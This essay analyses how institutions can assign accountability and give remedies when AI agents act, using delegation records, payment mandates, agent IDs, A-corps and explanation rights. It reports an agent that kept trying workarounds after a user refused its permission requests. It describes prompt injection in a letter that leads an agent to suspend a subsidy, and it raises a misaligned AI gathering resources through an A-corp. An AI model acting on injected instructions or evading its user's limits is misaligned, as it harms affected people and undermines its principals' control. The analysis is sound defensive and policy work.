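Under this design, an organisation keeps a current record of who may decide what, within which limits, and whether they may delegate it. For example, a finance director called Jane may approve supplier payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. She may also let a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-services suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent can pay a $3,800 invoice without asking anyone. It can also prepare a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, but people with authority over that amount must approve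 it. If two requests for $4,000 arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly allowance remains, the system reserves the money for one and refuses the other, so the two payments can't together exceed the limit.

If Jane's employer had ended her role the week before, her digital signature would still be genuine, but the system would refuse the payment. Blackburn and colleagues write that "Approval cannot cure a lack of authority," so the system would still refuse the payment if a colleague without the necessary authority clicked to approve it.

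This check should appeal to public bodies, whose officials have only the powers that the law gives them. If only the head of the housing office may stop a subsidy, a caseworker cannot give an agent that power. But the protocol compares her delegation with the organisation's record, which may not match the law. If a council recorded that a program holds a power that the law lets the council delegate only to people, the software would accept decisions that a court might reject.

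Blackburn and colleagues also acknowledge that their system would not stop a fraudster from deceiving a properly authorised person, or dishonest colleagues from approving each other's payments. They do not promise that the records would settle who is liable.

### Signed mandates for payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar ideas to shopping. It uses mandates, which are signed records of what a buyer has authorised. In the version that South describes, a buyer who wants running shoes for less than €100 signs an intent mandate stating those conditions. Once the agent has found a pair, she approves that exact purchase by signing a cart mandate. She can instead let the agent create the cart mandate if the purchase meets her conditions precisely.

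*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, describes a version with separate mandates for the checkout and the payment. Each has an open form, which lets the agent continue after the buyer has left, and a closed form for the final transaction. The merchant signs the checkout, and both closed mandates contain its hash. If somebody used the payment mandate for a different basket, the hashes would not match and verification would fail.

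A housing office could use this method. A caseworker's approval would contain a hash of one suspension, including the tenant's file number, the payroll record and the amount. If the agent later substituted another tenant, the approval would no longer match. Blackburn and colleagues use the same technique for bank transfers, where fraudsters may change the account number after somebody has approved the invoice.

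The hash proves only that nobody changed the case after the caseworker approved it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on AP2, notes more generally that the protocol does not guarantee that the information behind a mandate was trustworthy. If the agent had attached the wrong person's payroll record before the caseworker saw the file, the version she signed would contain that mistake.

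### Test results and standards

Checking a delegation chain takes very little time. Prakash tested the Agent Identity Protocol with two agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, creating, extending and verifying the tokens took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2,749, or 0.086 per cent of the total time. Delay is therefore a weak reason for an institution not to keep delegation records.

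Prakash also attacked the protocol 600 times, 100 times for each of six kinds of violation, which included using an action outside the scope, presenting an expired token and altering a token. The protocol rejected all 600 attacks. Ordinary signed tokens stopped only 400, because they do not limit the number of links or require a reason for each delegation. This is good evidence that the software enforces its own rules, but Prakash did not test an agent that uses permitted actions for a harmful purpose, and accepts that tokens cannot prevent this.

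Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. All of them lacked authentication. The standard now includes OAuth but doesn't require it.

A payment system can check a delegation record only if it can read the format, so agents from different vendors need common standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on such standards in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity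 standards could apply to agents. The proposal was open for comment until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses.

The project still seems to be at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on the responses, calls it "planned". NIST has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE.

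The OpenID Foundation is developing some of the missing parts, including the Shared Signals Framework and a standard way for a service to query a separate policy system about whether to permit a request. South warns that vendors could meanwhile build incompatible identity systems, leaving an agent with dozens of identities. Existing standards work reasonably well inside one organisation, so a housing office could start with its own agent and payment system. It would have more difficulty once the agent dealt with an employer's payroll service or another vendor's agent.

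### What a valid chain leaves open

Suppose the manager does authorise the agent to suspend subsidies when payroll data show undeclared income. The agent matches someone else's payroll record to the tenant and suspends her €600 subsidy. Every signature is genuine, the action is within scope and the token has not expired. The tenant wants to know why the agent suspended her subsidy, but the chain proves only that it had permission to suspend subsidies.

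An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do something its user did not want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several permission requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent was still within the limit they had tried to set.

Outsiders can exploit an agent's authority too. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a case of the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which an intermediary uses its authority for someone who has none. A letter to the housing office might contain a hidden instruction to suspend a neighbour's subsidy. If the agent followed it and its scope included suspensions, its request would pass every check in the table.

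Even a sound approval can go out of date. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a message still waiting in a queue when somebody withdraws approval for it. Similarly, the agent might prepare a suspension on Friday for Monday's payment run, and the tenant's payslips might arrive on Saturday. Zhou and Zhang argue that systems should reassess authority as the work proceeds, which here means checking again on Monday.

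A signature cannot make an unlawful act lawful. A delegation record for Robodebt could have shown which official authorised income averaging, and whether the permission depended on the change in law that the minister had agreed to pursue. This would have helped the royal commission, and some officials might have hesitated to sign. But if a senior official had approved income averaging without that condition, the software would have raised the same unlawful debts, even with a complete record of who authorised it.

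Records might even give an institution a new excuse for disowning what its agent does. Under the rule of apparent authority, the law can hold a principal to an act it did not authorise if a reasonable outsider would think it had. South and colleagues expect delegation records to reduce the need for this rule, because outsiders could check what an agent is authorised to do. That works for a bank with the right software, but a tenant who receives a letter from the housing office cannot inspect the record. If the agent offered her a repayment plan beyond its scope, the office might use the record to disown the offer, much as Australia's tax office disowned its letter to Pintarich. It would be fairer to use the record in disputes between the office and the vendor, and to hold the office to what its agent told the tenant.

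South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, as a model for disputes between organisations. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one fails to follow it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. By the same logic, a payment company that agreed to check delegation tokens but skipped the check would bear the loss.

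### Consent fatigue

A signature is also poor evidence that the signer understood what they approved. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will attract the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of requests within seconds. If each one needed her approval, she would soon approve them without reading them, a problem known as consent fatigue.

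Small studies suggest that users already let agents act without careful review. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of the 16 participants reported reading permission requests carefully, and 13 used the "always allow" button just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what would happen, for instance because it showed a routine-looking command that could run any code in a hidden script.

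In August 2026 Yan tested three ways of asking for permission on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them.

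Some participants decided on every action. For others, a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The rest set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How the group gave permission | Participants | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked |
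|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Decided on actions that a model referred | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| Set rules beforehand | 35 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

Rules can protect people by letting them decide calmly in advance, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves.

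Fatigue alone cannot explain this, because participants with rules received fewer requests (about 11 each) than those who decided on everything (18). Perhaps people who had already set rules felt in control. The approval rates are also not strictly comparable, since participants with rules saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask".

The experiment was a short simulation with nothing at stake, and some people may have liked the extra help. All 31 participants with rules who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which does not seem reckless. More worryingly, 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant read private messages when the task gave it no reason to.

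South recommends that software apply general limits automatically and ask a person only about unusual or risky requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings if it cannot. Yan's results also indicate that someone has to make firm choices in advance, and an institution is better placed to do so than an individual user. The housing office could let the agent send routine letters without asking, require a caseworker's decision before any suspension, and forbid it from changing a tenant's bank details.

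### Blaming whoever clicked

In Yan's group with rules, a person had approved nine in ten of the excessive actions that went ahead. An investigator who saw only the records of those approvals could easily blame the users, without knowing who had designed the requests or that most people who faced the same choice had also approved.

Delegation records could therefore strengthen what Elish called the moral crumple zone. The caseworker with 18 seconds per case would have put a valid digital signature on all 200 suspensions, including the tenant's. Her signature would look like proof that she had made a decision, but it would prove only that someone with her key had approved the file.

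This objection is strong against collecting signatures only from the person with the least power, but weaker against delegation records in general, because the same technology can identify the manager who authorised the agent to propose suspensions and the official who set the batch size. The office could also record what the caseworker saw, how long she had and whether she could refuse. If nobody could alter the log without detection, a tribunal could use it to distinguish a careless caseworker from one who never had a chance to check.

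A complete chain leads back to a person or an organisation the tenant can pursue, which matters because the agent that stopped her subsidy owns nothing. The chain does not guarantee that they can pay. A public housing office probably can, but a small company that runs agents for other people may have few assets or may have closed by the time she claims.

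## The view that the AI agent should have a legal identity of its own

Some writers propose creating a legal entity around the agent, with its own assets, so that the tenant would have another party to pursue. The law would first have to define "the agent", which is harder than defining a housing office or a caseworker.

### What counts as one agent?

Suppose the housing office starts its agent on Monday evening. The agent creates 40 copies of itself to divide up the tenancy files, and one copy passes the payroll matching to a cheaper model from another company. That model picks the wrong record, the copy suspends the tenant's subsidy, and by midnight all the copies have shut down. On Wednesday the vendor updates the main model. When the tenant complains on Friday, none of the software that made the mistake is still running. She could blame the model, the copy or the whole group, and a penalty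 on one might not affect the others.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, tell a similar fictional story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent creates 17 copies, which consult another company's model and a group of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can already direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task.

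Counting each model as one agent does not work well, because two copies of a model may have different instructions, while models from rival companies may work together on one task. Counting each copy as an agent is too fine-grained, since a copy may last only a few seconds. An agent that runs for months may also have its model, instructions and memory replaced one at a time, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent.

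### Identifiers for running systems

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) start from a small unit, the "instance", which is roughly one chat session with one user. They compare an instance's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and lets investigators find its maintenance history.

The ID contains an identifier and attributes. Every instance of a system shares one half of the identifier, and the other half is unique to each instance. The attributes could include a system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of past incidents, and links to the instances that created this one or that it created. The company that runs the model for customers, here the vendor, would issue the ID. A new session would get a new ID, a reopened session would keep its old one, and a model that a customer has trained further would count as a new system.

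In the housing office, each of the 40 copies would have an ID linked to the original agent's. An investigator could trace the copy that suspended the subsidy back to the session the office opened. The ID would not have to name the user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes "identity binding", which links an agent to an existing legal identity without necessarily making that identity public. For example, a vendor could keep the customer's name on file and disclose it only to a court.

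Chan and colleagues do not set out a formal procedure for withdrawing an ID, but if an agent starts sending malformed requests, a service can block its ID and notify the vendor, which may shut the agent down if it responds. Users can break the links between IDs by copying a conversation into a new session by hand, and people who run a model on their own computers have no vendor to issue an ID. Someone who attached a stolen ID to their own agent could get an innocent user accused, so Chan and colleagues warn against treating IDs as conclusive evidence. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people.

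### An identifier that names an owner

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-layer identity for AI agents that includes a decentralised identifier, which does not depend on a vendor. Software computes the identifier from the agent's own public key, so no central body has to issue it. A blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls, stores the identifier.

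| Layer | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A hash of the model, its architecture and its version | Version 2.1 |
| Behavioural | How the agent performs over time | Response time, share of requests refused |
| Cryptographic | The decentralised identifier and public key | A key that only this agent can sign for |
| Delegation | The owner's identifier, proof of ownership, permissions and dates | Alice lets the agent trade up to $50,000 for 30 days |

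The owner issues the delegation credential, which expires on a set date unless she revokes it earlier. In a worked example, Alice's trading agent usually responds in 200 milliseconds, with a tolerance of 45. When its response time reaches 280 milliseconds, the system warns her that somebody may have swapped the model, and she revokes the agent's authority while a $50,000 trade is pending. Trades above $10,000 must wait about 13 minutes. Her revocation takes effect about five minutes after the agent submitted the trade, so the system refuses it.

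A housing office could adopt the waiting period by holding every suspension for a few days, so that a caseworker could still cancel it. The behavioural check would help less, because a slow network can also raise response times and a carefully altered model might stay within the tolerance. The check could also miss an agent that matches the wrong payroll record at its usual speed.

The delegation layer shows which key holder accepted ownership, but that person may be using a pseudonym. *Binding Agent ID*, a 2025 design, tries to solve this by checking the operator's biometric data. Ramil and colleagues accept that their system can't make an owner pay more than the collateral locked up in advance. Recovering anything beyond that depends on a court that can find the owner and enforce a judgment.

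### Registers of agents

To use an identifier, a claimant needs somewhere to look it up. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for a tiered register of AI agents, modelled on company law. The EU already requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems, but its register records only that a system exists and who provides it. The register does not control what the system does in operation, and it probably does not cover most agents. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate.

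A universal register would burden many people whose agents never harm anyone. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes tracing an agent through the vendor's records after it has caused harm. The paper cites the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could see the attack but could not identify the source until its investigation connected with a separate one at OpenAI, whose agent was responsible. This tracing would not work for agents that run entirely on their owners' computers, and a register would miss any agent its owner did not register.

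### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an agent's action to a human principal, which is the purpose of the identifiers above. Thick identity identifies the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize it.

Supporters of this view argue that thin identity is not enough because principals cannot watch everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could most easily have stopped it. Similarly, the threat of losing resources it needs for its goal should deter an AI agent, whether or not it is conscious. But the penalty has to fall on the agent that acted. If Anna always takes the blame for her identical twin Betty, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty.

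One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, which many American states do not require of ordinary limited liability companies. A-corps would need new legislation in places such as Delaware, where a corporation's directors must be human.

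The owner would give the A-corp's master key to a managing agent, which could then issue delegation tokens to its sub-agents. A bank would check the signature on an instruction against a public register before accepting it. Any act with a valid signature would count as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. A court would not have to decide whether the housing office had used one agent or 41, because all of them would have signed for the same company.

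Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without anyone having to define it. Every agent needs money and computing power, and the A-corp would hold both. The managing agent would therefore have reason to give wide powers only to systems that shared its goals. An A-corp that chose badly would lose its assets and disappear, while better-organised ones survived.

This is the most speculative part of the proposal, which offers an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal penalties change. The simulation is some evidence that models take account of penalties they know about, but it does not show that AI-run companies would organise themselves this way. A wrong payroll match is also a mistake rather than a plan the agent could drop, so the threat of a penalty would have to work by making the agent check dates of birth more carefully. The office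 could just instruct it to do that.

One safety concern is that a misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from what people intended) could use an A-corp to gather resources. Arbel and colleagues answer that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that courts could see and confiscate what an A-corp held. The second point applies only to assets that the system keeps in the A-corp.

The rule about signatures suits contracts better than accidents. If the agent stopped the subsidy through a caseworker's account, the request would not carry the A-corp's signature, and the A-corp would not legally have acted. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check a signature. Partly for this reason, Arbel and colleagues would eventually require A-corps for agents that take significant actions in public, and might make businesses that fail to check credentials share liability.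 In the housing case, that business would be the office, which the tenant could already pursue.

### From electronic persons to bans

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties. It need not be conscious, so a company counts as a person. In 1992 the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a long-term status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

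In the United States, Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that existing company law already allowed software to control a business entity. Lynn LoPucki replied in 2018 that lawmakers should ban such entities because they would be useful mostly for crime. Wyoming and Tennessee have since recognised decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can govern them through software, often on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues treat these laws as a precedent but reject the anonymity that blockchains often provide. Their main answer to LoPucki is that the owners should be disclosed.

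Several state legislatures have instead voted against legal personhood for AI. Idaho ruled it out in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Both houses of Tennessee's legislature passed one in April, by 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, as AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Wisconsin's bill would also have barred AI systems from marrying.

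One motive for state laws denying AI personhood is the fear that companies would use it to evade responsibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should regulate*. Critics at The Regulatory Review call the laws premature and say they close the question permanently, but a legislature can repeal a statute. A better objection is that some of the bills mix the question of legal status with that of consciousness. Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, for example, would both deny AI systems legal personhood and declare them non-sentient. A state can refuse to let companies use software to evade responsibility without deciding whether the software is conscious.

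A law that only denied personhood to AI systems might not rule out A-corps, because the legal person would be the company. Ohio's bill seems to go further, since according to BeInCrypto it would also stop AI systems from owning property or directly managing employees.

### Who pays if the entity has no money?

When an A-corp causes harm, it pays first from its own assets, and its owners can lose what they invested. A court may make the owners pay more by "piercing the veil", for instance if they gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Owners also remain liable for harm they ordered or caused by creating the system negligently.

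Suppose the vendor puts the housing agent into an A-corp with €50,000. In the earlier example, 250 tenants lost a total of €450,000 in a year, so each would get €200 at most. The vendor could close the A-corp and start another with the same model the next day. It would also have little reason to spend €200,000 a year on testing if it could lose only €50,000. Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, an A-corp would be a separate legal entity, and its owners could use that to limit what they paid.

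Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They also argue that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented does not deter anything. But the tenant needs compensation either way, and strict liability can still affect how widely a vendor sells the agent.

A legislature could require more capital. With €450,000, the A-corp could pay all 250 tenants in full. But if a faulty update caused 1,000 wrongful suspensions, each tenant would get only a quarter of her loss. Requiring enough capital for the worst year would tie up €1.8 million and might exclude small operators. Compulsory insurance could cover a bad year more cheaply, though the vendor or the office could buy the same policy without creating an A-corp.

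The remaining option is to make the owners liable for whatever the entity cannot pay. Piercing the veil would do this only in some cases, and only after the tenant had won a second legal argument. Arbel and colleagues are willing to consider unlimited liability if experience shows it is necessary. The tenant could then recover the full amount from a solvent owner, but the law could have made that owner liable directly.

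With these safeguards, an A-corp would have almost nothing left to do in the housing case, because the tenant already knows who stopped her subsidy and the office has the money and the duty to pay it. The A-corp would also give the office and the vendor one more party to blame.

Legal identity could be more useful where there is no obvious institution behind the agent. If three people in different countries own a trading agent, a registered company gives a claimant a single defendant and assets protected from the owners' other debts. The company also still exists after the copies of the agent that caused the harm have shut down. But the three owners could form an ordinary company to run the agent, and the law could require the agent's identifier to name that company. This would achieve most of what thin identity is meant to achieve without putting AI systems in charge of a company's property.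 The tenant would still have to wait for her €600 a month while a court decided whether the company was liable.

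## The view that the affected person's remedy should come first

The tenant's rent is due this month, but a court might take years to decide who was at fault. Supporters of this view would have the housing office resume paying her €600 as soon as it finds that the payroll record is someone else's, and settle with the vendor later. They may still want a court to decide who was to blame, but without making her wait.

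Correcting a decision can take much less evidence than establishing who was at fault. A caseworker can compare the date of birth on the payroll record with the tenant's in five minutes, which is enough to restart the payment. A court deciding fault may need the vendor's test results, the contract, the delegation record and an account of how long the caseworker had for each file. Similarly, Robodebt's refunds came years before the compensation that depended partly on what officials had known.

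Waiting also harms the tenant far more than the office. €600 matters little to an office that pays thousands of subsidies, but a tenant without savings may lose her home, and a refund a year later will not get her home back.

### The steps of recourse

Suppose the office stops the subsidy on 1 March. The tenant first needs a notice that gives the date, the amount, the deadline for objecting and the fact that software was involved. Without it, she may learn of the decision only when her landlord asks for the rent, and by then the deadline may have passed.

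She also needs reasons specific enough to dispute. If the letter says that a named employer paid her €2,400 in January, she can answer that she has never worked there. She has no such answer if it says only that "your circumstances have changed". The Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

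The office then has to correct the data. If a caseworker restored the March payment but left the wrong payroll record on file, the agent could find the same mismatch in April and stop the subsidy again.

Correcting the record does not by itself undo the decision, so someone with the power to change the decision has to reconsider the case. This step is one of the safeguards in the British Articles 22A to 22D. Without it, the tenant may have to go to court over a mistake a caseworker could have fixed the same day.

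A caseworker is less likely to help if the office's policy is itself unlawful, because she will probably apply that policy again. The tenant then needs an appeal to somebody independent. Robodebt's internal reviewers worked for the department that had adopted income averaging, and it was members of an outside tribunal who rejected the method.

All of this takes time, and the tenant still has to pay rent, so she needs the office to pause its decision and keep paying until it has dealt with her objection. Otherwise, she could lose her home before winning her appeal.

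The last step is compensation. Four months of back payments would give her €2,400, but would not cover late fees or the interest on an emergency loan. Compensation matters even more when software wrongly rejects a job applicant, because the employer may have hired someone else.

### Should the office keep paying during a dispute?

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York welfare payments, the US Supreme Court held that the government must offer a hearing before it stops such payments, because stopping them might deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

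Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed the person's interest in the money, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. Unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg*, those disability benefits did not depend on financial need. A rent subsidy for people on low incomes is closer to the payments in *Goldberg*. Even under *Mathews*, a high error rate in the software would strengthen the tenant's case.

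A pause can be expensive. Suppose the agent proposes 200 suspensions, 40 of them wrong, every tenant objects, and the office needs two months to deal with the objections. If the office pauses the suspensions and keeps paying everyone, it pays €192,000 to the 160 tenants who were not eligible. If it stops the payments immediately, the 40 eligible tenants suffer €72,000 of harm, at the earlier figure of €1,800 each. The pause is then worth its cost only if the office later recovers more than €120,000 of the overpayments, or 62.5 per cent. If 100 of the 200 suspensions were wrong, the overpayments would be €120,000 and the harm €180,000, so the pause would be worthwhile even if the office recovered nothing.

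This comparison treats a euro lost by a poor tenant as equal to a euro lost by the office, which probably understates the case for a pause. But recovering overpayments from people on low incomes also causes hardship. The office could reduce both problems by dealing with objections within two weeks.

### What an explanation must contain

In the leading European case on explanations of automated decisions, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company refused to add to what it had already told her, citing trade secrecy.

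In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of the result that had lost her the contract. The company disclosed nothing more after the decision, but Vienna's city council refused to enforce it, so CK had to go to court again.

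An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision, because they cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The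 complexity of a company's system does not excuse it from this duty.

The judges also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that considers some of the information secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law conflicted with this rule because it generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

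An intelligible explanation is more useful to the tenant than a formula. But it is also easier to get wrong or to fake, as CK's case suggests, and she may not be able to tell. The words "actually applied" help only if an authority or court compares the explanation with the system. CK also waited more than five years after the 2019 decision for this ruling, in a dispute over a phone contract.

### Counterfactual explanations

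The Court of Justice of the EU suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes a similar proposal. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the data that would have led to a different decision, such as "if your income had been €3,000 higher, you would have received the loan". The company can give this explanation without revealing how the model works.

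To find such a change, a computer solves this problem:

min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's recorded data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model's output and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is small when the altered data give nearly the desired output, and the second, d(x, x′), measures how much the data changed. In practice, the computer looks for the smallest change that brings the output close enough to y′, raising λ, the weight on the first term, until it finds one.

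A change of one euro and a change of one month are not comparable, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that item typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of item k, which is the median of people's distances from the median.

Suppose the housing agent adds one point for every €100 of monthly earnings and two points for every month since the tenant last confirmed who lives in her home. It suspends the subsidy if the score is above 30. The wrong payroll record lists her monthly earnings as €2,400, and she last confirmed her household six months ago. The MAD is €600 for earnings and two months for the time since confirmation.

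| Data | Earnings | Months since confirmation | Score | Distance from recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | €2,400 | 6 | 24 + 12 = 36 | 0 |
| With lower earnings | €1,800 | 6 | 18 + 12 = 30 | 600 / 600 = 1 |
| With a more recent confirmation | €2,400 | 3 | 24 + 6 = 30 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |

The smallest change is the one in earnings, so the office would tell the tenant that her subsidy would have continued if she had earned €1,800 instead of €2,400. From this she learns that the office thinks she earns €2,400, though as advice it is absurd, since nobody should have to earn less to keep a subsidy. She actually earns €1,100, which gives a score of 23, so she can show that the decision was wrong.

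The result would change if earnings varied less among tenants. With a MAD of €300, the change in earnings would have a distance of 2, so the more recent confirmation would be the smallest change. The office would then tell her that she should have confirmed her household three months ago. This is true, and she could follow the advice in future, but she would not learn that the payroll record was wrong.

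Wachter and colleagues distinguish explanations that help people contest a decision from those that help them get a better result next time. Advice is useful only if it concerns something the person can change, but evidence that a decision was wrongful may concern something they cannot. In one of their experiments, a model predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test scores. For some Black students, the counterfactual changed both their test score and their race, to white. Students cannot change their race, but this explanation would be very useful in a discrimination complaint.

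Counterfactuals help less when the rule itself is unlawful. Under Robodebt, the department could have told the woman in the earlier example that she would have owed nothing if her employer had reported no earnings for the year. She would still not have learned that the department had spread her earnings over months when she had no job. An office should therefore always state the rule it applied, the data it used and where the data came from, even if it also gives a counterfactual.

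### The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act

The right in CK's case covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the housing office might avoid it by showing that its caseworker had reviewed the suspension properly. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has no such limit. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an institution makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

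The high-risk systems are those in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, which probably covers the housing agent. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

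It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, shows that the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the later date does not apply to it directly.

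However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, Section 1. An institution could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. A tenant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. She could add that, according to the regulation's preamble, which Holistic AI reproduces, the delay was needed because standards were not ready and some countries had not yet set up their national authorities. Neither problem prevents a housing office from explaining why it stopped a payment. The tenant's reading seems better, but the institution's argument is serious.

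Public bodies may have even longer to comply for systems they already use. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities. If that grace period also covers Article 86, a tenant whose office bought its agent in 2026 might have no right to an explanation under the AI Act until August 2030.

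### Colorado's new law

Colorado's law has a firmer start date and covers more of the steps, but omits the pause and the independent appeal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and public benefits. It covers software that "materially influences" a decision, for example by scoring or ranking people, so an institution cannot avoid the law just by having an employee make the final choice.

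The institution must disclose its use of such software before the software influences a decision, but a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell people how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. A reference to payroll data might be enough to make the tenant suspicious. But the bill does not clearly entitle her to be told why the software reached its result, and she could miss a month's payment before the letter arrived.

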